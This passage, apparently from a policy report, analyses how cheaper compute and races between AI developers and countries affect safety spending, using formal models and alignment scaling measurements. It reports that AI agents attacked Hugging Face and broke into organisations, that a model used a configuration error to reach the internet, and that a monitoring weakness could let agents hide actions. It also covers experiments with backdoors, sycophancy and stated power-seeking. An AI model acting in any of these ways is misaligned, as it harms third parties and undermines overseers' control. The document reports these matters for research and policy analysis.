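If a developer multiplies both uses of compute by c, its odds of safety change by a factor of c^(α − θβ). Increasing both uses therefore lowers the odds if θ is greater than α/β. Claim 1 of the paper is that the same condition applies in equilibrium. If developers are identical, cheaper compute lowers the chance of a safe outcome exactly when θ exceeds α/β. The condition is reversed in the paper's introduction, but the abstract, Claim 1 and the algebra all match the version here.

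Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold for θ is 1, and each developer starts at s = 9, or 90% safe. Each then doubles both its safety compute and its performance compute.

- At θ = 1.5, s is multiplied by 2^(−0.25) and falls to 7.57, which makes the developer 88.3% safe.
- At θ = 0.5, s is multiplied by 2^0.25 and rises to 10.70, which makes the developer 91.5% safe.

A developer that doubles its performance compute would need 2.83 times as much safety compute to stay at 90% if θ = 1.5, but only 1.41 times as much if θ = 0.5.

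The difference becomes very large over several doublings. OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025. If a developer started with a tenth of its compute in safety and its performance compute grew 17-fold, it could keep the same odds of safety only by raising the safety share to 31% at θ = 1.5, but could cut the share to 2.6% at θ = 0.5.

Better safety methods (a higher A) can make up for a bad θ. If θ were 1.5 and a developer's compute grew 2.5-fold a year with the same split, A would have to rise by about 26% a year to keep the developer's odds steady.

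#### How rivals change the split

The calculations so far are simple arithmetic about compute. In the equilibrium, the developers also choose a new split when the price changes. For two identical developers, any of whom can cause a disaster, the best choices satisfy two conditions:

money spent on safety = α × σ × (½ + d) ÷ (1 + s)

money spent on performance = β × σ × [¼ − θ × (½ + d) ÷ (1 + s)]

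The price of compute does not appear on the right-hand side of either equation. If the price halved and s stayed the same, the developers would spend the same amount of money and get twice as much compute for both safety and performance. But doubling both changes s unless θ = α/β. If s falls, extra safety compute becomes more valuable and extra performance more dangerous, so the developers move money from performance to safety. This reduces the fall in safety but does not prevent it.

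The table shows the solutions to these conditions for α = β = 0.5 and d = 0.5, with A chosen so that each developer starts at 90%.

| | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1 | θ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer's chance of no disaster at the old price | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| After doubling both uses, with a fixed split | 91.5% | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| After the price halves, in equilibrium | 91.0% | 90.0% | 89.4% |
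| Safety's share of spending at the old price | 33% | 40% | 50% |
| Safety's share of spending at half the price | 30% | 40% | 54% |

In this example, compute growth moves the safety share and the level of safety in opposite directions. At θ = 1.5, each developer raises its safety share from 50% to 54% and uses about 2.1 times as much safety compute, but becomes less safe. At θ = 0.5, each spends about 8% less money on safety but becomes safer, because compute is cheaper and the smaller budget buys 84% more safety compute. So an official can't tell from a change in the safety share alone whether a developer has become safer.

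Jensen and colleagues tested their claims numerically but did not prove them. They chose a finite set of parameter values, computed the equilibrium for each, and accepted a claim if it held in every case. A claim could still fail for values they did not try. Claim 1 is better supported than the others because, for identical developers in the range used here, the two spending conditions lead to the same result.

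### Subsidising one developer

Governments usually give grants or cheap computing time to chosen users rather than making compute cheaper for everyone. In the model, this lowers r for one developer. If two developers start out identical, a very small subsidy to one has about half the effect on joint safety of the same subsidy to both. It therefore reduces safety whenever θ is greater than α/β.

A very large subsidy has the opposite effect. Claim 2 is that the chance of a safe outcome approaches 100% as one developer's price approaches zero, as long as d is above zero. The other developers can hardly compete, so the subsidised one no longer has to put performance first and can spend its cheap compute on safety. At θ = 1.5, a government that raised its subsidy gradually would make the outcome less safe at first and safer later.

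Claim 2 is a weak basis for policy. It depends on developers caring about performance only to beat their rivals. A company that earns more from a better system even without competition would still have reason to improve performance, and Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that the claim would then not be strictly true. The subsidy might also have to be enormous. In most of the paper's examples, the subsidised developer pays half price, which is not enough to produce this effect. India's public programme covers a similar share of the hourly price, about 43%, but most of its users are small firms and researchers who are not racing to build the most advanced AI.

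If one developer gets more performance out of the same compute (a higher B), which developer it is safer to subsidise depends on the trade-off, θ. When θ is high, it is safer to subsidise the stronger developer, because a bigger lead reduces the pressure on it. When θ is low and any developer can cause a disaster, it is safer to subsidise the weaker one, because a bigger gap would lead the weaker developer to spend less on safety. If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising the stronger developer is safer for any θ above −1. In the paper's example, where one developer is twice as productive, subsidising neither is safest at the highest values of θ.

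Jensen and colleagues define a safety-conscious developer as one that believes safety is hard to achieve. In their model, a government should favour this developer only in some cases. Subsidising it is better than subsidising its rival if the rival is extremely overconfident and only the winner can cause a disaster. If the two differ only moderately, subsidising the safety-conscious developer can do more harm than subsidising the rival, because the rival cuts its own safety work to keep up. The result favouring the safety-conscious developer also fails if any developer can cause a disaster.

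Jensen and colleagues then try a second definition, a developer that expects to lose more from a disaster. For many parameter values, subsidising its less worried rival is safer than subsidising it, because the worried developer doesn't give up much safety when it falls behind, while the rival has less reason to take risks once it is ahead. A ministry that picks a national champion for its good safety record should therefore ask how the champion's competitors will respond. It could make the subsidy conditional on a stated level of safety, an option that Jensen and colleagues leave for future work.

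### How safety methods scale with compute

A developer in the model must increase its safety compute in proportion to Xp^(θβ/α) to keep its safety constant. If that exponent is above 1, the developer must devote a growing share of its compute to safety. The same condition determines whether cheaper compute reduces safety.

In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) measured a similar exponent, which describes how quickly the compute needed to bring a model to a fixed safety target grows with its number of parameters. The comparison assumes that the compute for a model's original training is proportional to its size, so an exponent below 1 means that safety work uses a shrinking share of training compute as models grow.

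The first measurement used public data on Pythia models that other researchers had trained for simple tasks such as recognising spam. In each round of training, a program searched for small changes to the text that would fool the model, and the model then trained on those examples. Canale added up the compute used until no more than 10% of attacks succeeded. The total was about 0.3% of the original training compute for the smallest model and 0.03% for the largest.

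For the second study, he trained small add-ons for Qwen2.5 models to correct unwanted behaviour, such as choosing false answers or agreeing with whatever the user believes (sycophancy). The last column below shows the factor by which safety compute grows when a model's size doubles, so a figure under 2 means safety's share shrinks as models grow.

| Fault to correct | Model sizes (parameters) | Exponent | Safety compute if size doubles |
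|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on a spam filter | 7.6 million to 2.6 billion | 0.60 | × 1.5 |
| False answers | 0.5 to 72 billion | −0.05 | × 0.97 |
| Stated wish for power, money or survival | 0.5 to 72 billion | 0.48 | × 1.4 |
| Sycophancy | 0.5 to 72 billion | 0.89, too uncertain to classify | × 1.9 |
| Hidden backdoor | 0.5 to 14 billion | Undetermined | Unknown |

Three of the five results match the favourable case in Jensen and colleagues' model, in which cheaper compute improves safety, and none clearly matches the unfavourable case. This is the most direct evidence available on whether cheaper compute improves or worsens safety, since Canale found no earlier study that measured how the cost of a fixed safety target changes with size. It is weak evidence about the most advanced systems, about which he makes no claim.

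Several things could have made the exponents too low. The smaller Pythia models went through more rounds of training than the larger ones, which probably inflated their costs. In the Qwen tests on false answers and stated wishes, the exponent rose towards 1 among the larger models, so a line fitted to all sizes could understate the cost for even larger models. Canale also proves that this kind of error should be expected if a fault is a mixture of several, each growing at its own rate.

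The most worrying result involved a backdoor. Canale trained the models to give a hostile reply whenever a secret trigger appeared in the prompt, and then tried to remove the behaviour. 128 to 256 training examples were enough when the trigger was known, but ordinary safety training without that knowledge failed at four of the five model sizes. If nobody knows how to trigger a fault, the effort needed to correct it may depend much more on finding it than on compute.

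Other studies that Canale reviews found mixed effects of size, sometimes within one family of models. As a visual version of Qwen2.5 grew from 7 to 72 billion parameters, its tendency to guess from the text without using the image fell from 27.5% to 4.7%, but its tendency to agree with the user about what the image showed rose from 72.4% to 95.3%. Researchers using a lie detector on Llama 3 models found that undetected deception fell from 34% at 1 billion parameters to 14% at 405 billion. However, larger models were more vulnerable to harmful examples planted in their training data.

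No single value of θ therefore covers all of AI safety. In Canale's simplified model of a developer that has to keep correcting several faults, the fault with the fastest-growing cost determines whether safety work outgrows the budget in the long run. Good results on spam filters and false answers would not help much if the cost of controlling one dangerous ability had an exponent of 1.3.

### When rivals answer extra safety with extra speed

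Jensen and colleagues' model doesn't include time, so it can't show whether developers use cheaper compute to finish sooner. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing laboratories over the period from an AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human experts in every field. Each laboratory starts by using half its compute for research on stronger models, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers. Total compute doubles every six months.

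At that pace the period lasts 18 months and has a 75% probability of ending in catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises the laboratories' joint profits, only 0.06% of compute goes to research on stronger models, the period lasts 69 months and the risk is about 6%. All of these figures depend on scenario assumptions. The 18-month and 75% figures come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose or fitted most of the other inputs.

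The gap between 18 and 69 months comes from what each laboratory gains by being early. Gan measures the benefit of waiting by how much each month of delay reduces the cumulative hazard, a running total of the danger. Under the common rule, the laboratories accept another month of delay if it cuts the hazard by at least 0.25 points. A competing laboratory requires a cut of at least 8.3 points. Of this, 0.25 comes from the ordinary cost of waiting for profits, 0.5 from each laboratory counting only a third of the danger it creates, and 7.5 from the better chance of winning by being early.

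Gan set the last figure, rather than measuring it, so that the laboratories would choose to put half their compute into research, as they do in the scenario. The model therefore shows how strong the pressure to win would have to be to explain such a race, but not whether the pressure is that strong.

Requiring more safety research helps less than one might expect, because the laboratories respond by speeding up.

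| Safety share required of every laboratory | Research share they choose | Risk when competing | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50.0% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75.0% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Judging by Gan's results for more productive safety research, a required 25% safety share would lower the risk to about 46% if the laboratories kept research at half their compute. Their faster research raises it to 53.6%, cancelling about a quarter of the benefit. The requirement still removes more than 21 percentage points of risk without limiting speed.

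The model probably exaggerates the response. With 25% of compute in safety and 75% in research, its laboratories have none left for customers. This doesn't lower their payoff, which excludes revenue from customers. Real companies need that revenue to pay for their chips, so they would be slower to give it up.

Gan's model also leaves out one way growth could help. In the model, safety knowledge depends on safety's share of compute, not on the amount. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), points out that even if this share stays constant, safety research gets more compute as the total grows. If safety research benefits from the extra chips, the risk from racing is lower than the table suggests.

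The common rule of 69 months is not a realistic target for a regulator. A rule that capped the delay at 12 months would reduce the risk from 75% to 47%. If the risk at full speed were only 25%, the common rule without a cap would lower it to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69.

#### Can rivals slow down without a rule?

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that profit-seeking firms can sometimes restrain themselves. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI, while safety advances at a steady rate regardless of what they choose. If the leading system gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms race when the danger is low. When it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the leader pauses until safety or its rival catches up. At levels in between, the firms may do either,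 depending on their expectations.

Faster progress in safety makes restraint easier to sustain. If growth in compute sped up progress in capabilities but not in safety, racing would become more likely, other things being equal. Secrecy also makes racing more likely, because a firm with hidden models can build a lead before its rival notices. A government that wants developers to hold back could therefore help just by requiring them to disclose what their unreleased systems can do.

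How much developers spend on safety also depends on how close the prize is. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which developers who skip safety work move faster but may suffer a setback that wipes out their gains. Safe development is attractive in a long race because developers earn steady income along the way, but speed matters more when the race is short and the prize is big. More compute can therefore weaken the incentive to work on safety if it brings the prize closer.

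If skipping safety makes developers 50% faster in a short race, safe development prevails without regulation when the chance of a setback is above 78%. Between 33% and 78%, developers would be better off if they were all safe, but unsafe developers do better than safe ones, so others copy them. Regulation helps in this range. Below 33%, Han and colleagues find that developers as a group gain from taking the risk. However, their measure of welfare counts only developers, so the finding gives a government no reason to permit a risk that falls on everyone else.

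The same team later found, in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), that penalizing unsafe developers can hold back useful innovation when the risk is low, while rewarding safe developers avoids this problem. Free computing time would be one such reward, though the results on subsidies above show that it can also intensify the race.

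### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the American president. Each company promised internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, a team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. It doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI or require them to publish the audits.

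Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before from being early. The audits could lower the risk by increasing safety work. But even if the accord led every company to put 25% of its compute into safety, which it does not require, the risk in Gan's scenario would fall only to 53.6%, based on his results for higher safety shares.

This reading is right about what the accord contains but could be too pessimistic about its effects. In Gan's model, safety work never delays a release, but in practice an auditor who finds a serious fault might persuade the board to delay one for some months, which would affect speed. Gan acknowledges that his model doesn't measure how well the audits and committees work, and outsiders can't judge this until the companies or their auditors publish results.

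If one of the three laboratories in the model voluntarily cut its research to the level of the common rule, the other two would reduce theirs only from 50% to 35% of compute. The risk would fall to 57%, and this reduction would be a little over a quarter of what a rule that binds everyone would achieve.

### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

Developers did slow down in 2026 without being legally required to. In August, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety, according to Heath's (2026) TIME article *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI gave two reasons in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Its AI agents had attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July, and early tests suggested that its coming Astra model might have critical cyberattack abilities.

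Anthropic announced in the same month that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests.

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used compression tool. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research also reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI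 said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

All these pauses followed incidents or alarming tests, and none of the companies linked them to the price or supply of compute, so they are not evidence of whether θ is above or below the threshold. They fit best with Fudenberg and Koh's result that firms hold back when the danger is high enough, although a company might also pause to protect its reputation or avoid lawsuits. OpenAI's shift of resources in August was probably a real increase in safety investment, but the company gave no amount that could be added to a safety total.

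The pauses also don't show that developers would accept a long delay. The September pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. In Gan's model, three evenly matched laboratories each have a 33.3% chance of winning the commercial prize. Finishing 11 days late lowers a laboratory's chance to 32.7%, and finishing a year late lowers it to 17%.

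## How a country's lead or lag in compute affects its safety choices

In most formal models of technology races, a country far ahead can take more safety precautions than one with a rival close behind. A compute lead improves safety only if the country uses it to take those precautions rather than to move faster, and it helps less if the rival copies the leader's advances or responds by taking bigger risks. The evidence is mainly models with assumed values, plus a few company policies and government statements. There is no good data on whether countries with larger compute leads spend more on safety.

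### The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams, which could be countries, racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins and avoids a disaster with probability s.

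A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the laggard, while letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e). The laggard gives up if the second amount is at least as large, which means that s is no more than Δ ÷ e. The leader therefore chooses

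s = Δ ÷ e

or complete safety if Δ is larger than e. At maximum enmity, a leader that is ahead by 0.8 runs a 20% risk of disaster, and one that is ahead by 0.2 runs an 80% risk. Capability and safety have the same units, so a lead of 1 would let a country take every precaution and still tie with a rival that takes none.

To get an average risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and µ. With n teams that all know each other's capabilities, the risk of disaster is

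1 − µ ÷ (e × (n + 1)) if µ is less than e

1 − µ ÷ (e × (n + 1)) + (µ − e)^(n+1) ÷ (e × (n + 1) × µ^n) otherwise

With two teams and µ = e, the risk is 1 − 1/3, or 67%. Five teams would raise it to 83%. A larger µ spreads the teams further apart and lowers the risk. For two teams with µ = 2 and e = 1, the risk is 42%.

If compute adds to capability, the effect of a national compute programme on safety depends on whether the country building it is ahead or behind. A leader that adds compute widens the gap and can take more precautions, but it cuts precautions when a laggard adds compute and narrows the gap. If both gain the same amount of capability, safety does not change.

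Knowledge of capabilities also matters. The table applies the formulas in Armstrong and colleagues' paper to two teams with maximum enmity.

| µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, so the risk is high only if a weak team wins. When both teams know both capabilities, the risk is high whenever the teams are close in capability, even if both are strong. Lower enmity can reverse the order of the last two columns. At µ = 1 and e = 0.5, the risk is 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if each team knows both.

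### When the stronger country might not win

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the slightest advantage in score guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. If a state's score is higher by d, its chance of winning is

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × d))

where m is the decisiveness of the race. With a score advantage of 0.2, a state has a 73% chance of winning at m = 5 and 98% at m = 20.

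Races are generally more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that small leads matter more to the outcome, because cutting safety then raises the chance of winning by more. Decisiveness (m) also determines whether openness helps. In one example, with µ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, the race is safer if both states know each other's capability, as long as m is below about 6. Above that, it is safer if each knows only its own. Learning that the gap is wide makes the race safer, while learning that it is narrow makes both sides cut precautions, and the second effect outweighs the first when small leads decide the outcome.

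AI may be moving towards the dangerous end of this range. Early in a technology's development, nobody knows which approach will work, so extra resources have an uncertain effect. In AI, more training compute now brings predictable gains, so the result depends less on luck. But an advantage in compute is only partly public. Estimates of China's total, for example, are uncertain.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with Cold War cases. After the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States prioritised its delayed satellite programme and launched a satellite four months later. Soviet leaders also exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles, hoping the Americans would give up. The Americans believed they were far behind and built faster. By 1961 the United States had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four. These cases fit the model, but they are weak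 evidence for it because the researchers chose them as illustrations and because building more missiles is not the same as cutting safety.

### The argument for a larger compute lead

Defenders of a larger lead argue that more compute produces better models, and that a country with much better models can spend time and chips on safety instead of matching every advance its rival makes. They therefore want the country to build more data centres, restrict its rival's access to chips and protect its research from theft.

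In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), Scott Alexander estimates that the United States has ten times as much compute as China, a lead he considers worth one to two years. The safety laws then under discussion would mostly require large developers to publish safety policies, test for dangerous abilities and report the results.

He estimates the cost of such testing from the budgets of two non-profit groups that do similar work, METR ($5 million a year) and Apollo Research ($15 million). A large company might pay $25 million, about 0.1% of the $25 billion or more that he expects training GPT-6 to cost. People at AI companies told him that delay, staff and complexity would bring the cost closer to 1%. Outside audits and chips that report their location might add another 1%, and a combined 2% would reduce a tenfold lead to about 9.8-fold.

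The table converts this and some larger changes into time, assuming that each equal ratio of compute is worth the same number of months.

| Change | Remaining lead | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules add 2% to costs | 9.8 to 1 | 3 to 6 days |
| Safety rules add 10% to costs | 9.1 to 1 | 2 to 4 weeks |
| Safety's share of American compute rises from 5% to 25% | 7.9 to 1 | 5 to 11 weeks |
| Chip sales to China reduce the lead to 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 8 to 17 months |

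The last row reflects Alexander's main comparison. He cites Institute for Progress projections that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 without smuggling, 10 times as much with it, and about twice as much if Washington allowed sales of advanced chips to China. These figures cover only new compute, so the total lead would take longer to fall. They still support his point that export policy affects the lead far more than the safety rules he describes.

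Safety rules might help the country that leads in compute. Astral Codex Ten notes that rules on data centre security make it harder for spies to steal models, and that chip tracking would make smuggling easier to stop. Visible American caution might also help Chinese officials who want more safety work in their country.

Alexander's cost figures are rough estimates, but his conclusion about disclosure and testing rules holds even if the figures are five times too low. The conclusion does not extend to every rule called AI regulation, and Alexander himself gives a Colorado law as a counterexample. That law makes schools, hospitals and small firms assess the AI tools they use, which could discourage adoption in ways that no compute lead would offset. His conclusion also does not show that the United States could pause for a year, since that might use up the whole lead.

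*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives a more favourable estimate of how long a leader can pause. It models a leading country and a follower six months behind, using scenario figures from the AI Futures Project. If both race, the probability of a catastrophe in the model is 80%. The leader can instead pause for 12 months before the follower catches up, and continuing only its safety research during that time lowers the probability to 29%.

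A wider lead allows a longer pause. Gan represents chip restrictions by cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter. This extends the longest possible pause to 13.5 months and lowers the risk to 24%. Halving the rate at which the leader's ideas reach the follower extends the pause to 15.2 months and lowers the risk to 18%. These results suggest that a country trying to gain time for safety should consider both measures, but they do not prove that secrecy works better than chip controls, because the two changes differ in size and probably in cost.

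### Why a lead may not buy safety

#### Rivals respond

A country that sees its rival pulling away may take more risks. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a moderately hostile or weak laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. But according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, a wider gap in this model increases the risk when enmity is high. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a wider gap reduces the risk even at maximum enmity. The models therefore give conflicting results for a leader facing a very hostile rival, the case that defenders of a compute lead worry about most.

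A rival can also respond to a country's lead by building more chips of its own. Alexander considers the claim that a very large American lead would move chip independence from roughly fifth to first among China's national priorities, but he finds it too speculative to justify giving up the lead. China is already trying to expand its chip production many times over, so the extra effect of a larger American lead would be hard to detect.

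#### Ideas spread

Ideas reach other countries through publications, staff who change jobs, and theft. In Gan's model, the follower gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's ideas. This figure comes from his assumptions about how far behind the follower is and how fast it can catch up, not from measurement.

The effect on a pause is less damaging than it first appears. A leader that stops has nothing new to copy, so the follower slows as it approaches and has to rely on its own research. In a simplified version of the model with constant research speeds,

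catch-up time ÷ original lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

where u is the follower's progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research when the leader halts. If copying provides 80% of the follower's progress, u is 4 and the ratio is about 2. A six-month lead then lasts 12 months. If the follower relies only on its own research, it lasts six.

The bigger problem is that the follower's systems can also cause a disaster. Gan's figure of 29% applies only if the danger from both countries ends when the first one completes the most advanced system in his model. If the follower continues until it completes its own, the probability of disaster is 94%, compared with 99% if neither country had slowed down. A compute lead can allow a country to do more safety work at home, but it does little to reduce the danger from an unsafe system abroad unless the follower adopts the leader's safety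 methods.

The timing of restraint also matters. In the same model, a domestic rule that caps the leader's risk in each month raises the global probability of catastrophe from 80% to 97%, because it slows the leader most at the end, when systems are most dangerous and the follower can catch up. Allocating a fixed 5% of compute to research on stronger models and 25% to safety lowers the probability to 41%, because it spreads the delay over the whole period.

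#### A lead may pay for speed

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader gains nothing from winning by a large margin, so it uses its whole lead for safety. But a real leader can also use its lead to release products and earn revenue sooner, and a government may want military systems as soon as possible. The model's result that wide leads produce safety therefore depends partly on an assumption about what leaders want.

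A national lead in compute also doesn't put any one company ahead of its domestic rivals. Most American AI compute belongs to a few companies that compete with each other. A developer that is a year ahead of China but only a week ahead of its American rivals still has reason to hurry. To use the national lead to improve safety, the US government would need to restrain all the leading American developers together or persuade them to restrain themselves.

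### What Anthropic and governments have said

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which covers catastrophic risks, provides some evidence that companies see safety as depending on their lead. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version, from 2023, committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

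Anthropic says that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research, though it adds that this had not yet happened. The earlier promise was also weaker than it looked, because Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who pushed for the change.

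Anthropic's reasoning closely matches the models, but it concerns a company's position in a market rather than a country's position. It also concerns stated intentions, and Anthropic did pause some of its riskier training in August 2026. The July 2026 version of the policy makes weak safeguards harder to excuse in one respect, because both the board and the trust that helps oversee the company must approve the risk report if Anthropic relies heavily on rivals' risks to justify going ahead.

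Governments have acknowledged the risks of advanced AI while continuing to compete. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which 28 countries, including the United States and China, raised concerns about catastrophic risks. It also cites President Biden's October 2023 order, which required developers to share safety test results with the American government.

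President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI in January 2025, and in July his administration published an AI plan titled *Winning the Race*. Later the same week, China's government issued a plan for global AI governance that called for international cooperation. China nevertheless aims to have about six times as much AI compute in 2030 as in 2025. Plans like these are poor evidence of safety spending, because a government can issue one without funding anything.

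### Could self-interest lead to a moratorium?

Roussel and colleagues ask whether two self-interested states would ever both stop developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant fields. Each state can race or pause. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, while a state that pauses removes that risk but is more likely to lose. The result depends on four variables:

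- The capability gap (Δ) is the leader's advantage from compute, research and the size of its economy.
- The winner's advantage (W) is how much a state loses if its rival wins safely, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (the whole value of winning).
- The cost of losing control (C) is a multiple of the value of a safe win, so C = 2 means a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good.
- Technological uncertainty (σ) covers doubts about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. More uncertainty makes the winner harder to predict.

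A state prefers to pause, given that its rival also pauses, if

C ≥ W ÷ (1 − s) × (1 − exp(−(1 − s) ÷ σ)) × L − 1

where s is 0.85, the safety level of a state that races, and L is the state's chance of losing if both pause. If the rival is racing, the state prefers to pause only if

C ≥ s × W ÷ (1 − s) × (exp((1 − s) ÷ σ) − 1) × L − 1

The table gives the values of C that follow from these formulas.

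| Case | A mutual pause can last if C is above | A mutual pause is the only stable outcome if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Equal states, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Equal states, W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Equal states, W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Leader ahead by 0.2, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

For the equal states in the first row, racing is the only stable outcome when C is below 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, both may pause or both may race, depending on whether they trust each other. Above 8.9, each would pause even if its rival raced. A pause is easier to reach when the winner's advantage is smaller or there is more uncertainty.

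With a lead of 0.2, the leader would win 88% of the time if both countries paused, and it prefers to pause even against a racing rival once C exceeds about 1.4. The laggard doesn't pause until C reaches 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. A compute lead can therefore make the leader more willing to pause and the laggard less willing.

A government that regards losing control as close to extinction would presumably put C far above all these thresholds. Roussel and colleagues argue that perceptions are moving toward this view, citing open letters, polls and the new safety institutes. Most of their evidence comes from Western researchers and the American public, and they do not directly measure what American or Chinese leaders believe. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute,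 which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

The model's version of a moratorium is also more attractive than a real one might be. When both states pause, one of them still wins and gets the full benefit of safe superintelligence, but a real moratorium might bring no such benefit for decades. The model runs for only one round, so neither state can agree to pause and secretly resume later.

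### Agreements while compute keeps growing

Gan's paper deals mainly with secret cheating. He considers a 36-month pause in which two countries stop developing stronger models but continue safety research. The gap between their models stays the same, but in his example their stocks of chips double every six months, so a country that cheats later in the pause has more chips to use. A secret programme by the follower would need 12 months to reach the leader's level if it began on the first day, 8.6 months if it began after one year, and 5.7 months if it began after two.

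The other country has to discover the programme within that time. In Gan's example, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country, cheating successfully is worth 3.2 and an open race is worth 1. A cheat caught in time ends up in an open race. If the chance of timely discovery is p, cheating does not pay when

1 × p + 3.2 × (1 − p) ≤ 2.5

which requires p to be at least 32%. As the available time shrinks, inspectors have to work more intensively to maintain that chance, and monitoring costs more. Neither country will pay more than the 1.5 that it gains from avoiding a race. At the assumed price of monitoring, the agreement needs a response time of at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below that at month 18.9.

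| Assumptions | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| Gan's main example | 18.9 |
| Both countries also do the same amount of safety research, with verification | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot start |
| Resuming development takes one month after discovery | 14.8 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Cannot start |

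Matched safety research helps because it makes keeping the agreement safer, and so more valuable, without making cheating more attractive. With monitoring at half the cost, the limit falls at month 31.8 because the remaining pause is then shorter than the time a cheat would need to catch up. Even before these dates, the agreement is possible but not guaranteed, because an open race is also a stable outcome.

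The AI Futures Project has proposed that the United States and China pause for five years, from 2035 to 2040. In Gan's main example, that agreement would fail less than a third of the way through unless monitoring improved or its terms changed. Inspectors could tighten their standards each year, or the countries could agree to restart earlier. A limit on new data centres would address the problem more directly, because catch-up time would stop shrinking if compute stopped growing.

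A compute lead favours the agreement in this example. A follower six months behind but with equal compute could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. In Roussel and colleagues' model, by contrast, a wider gap makes the laggard less willing to pause. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) finds that when the rewards of leadership are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is in a middle range. In its proposed bargain, the laggard gives up one kind of technology in exchange for the leader's discoveries in other areas. A government that wants such an agreement should therefore not assume that a bigger lead always improves the chances of reaching one.

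Gan chose the national payoffs and the monitoring cost himself, without data to support them, so the months are illustrations, not forecasts. When he replaces the assumed risks with those from his own scenario, an agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to cheating, and the follower knows this.

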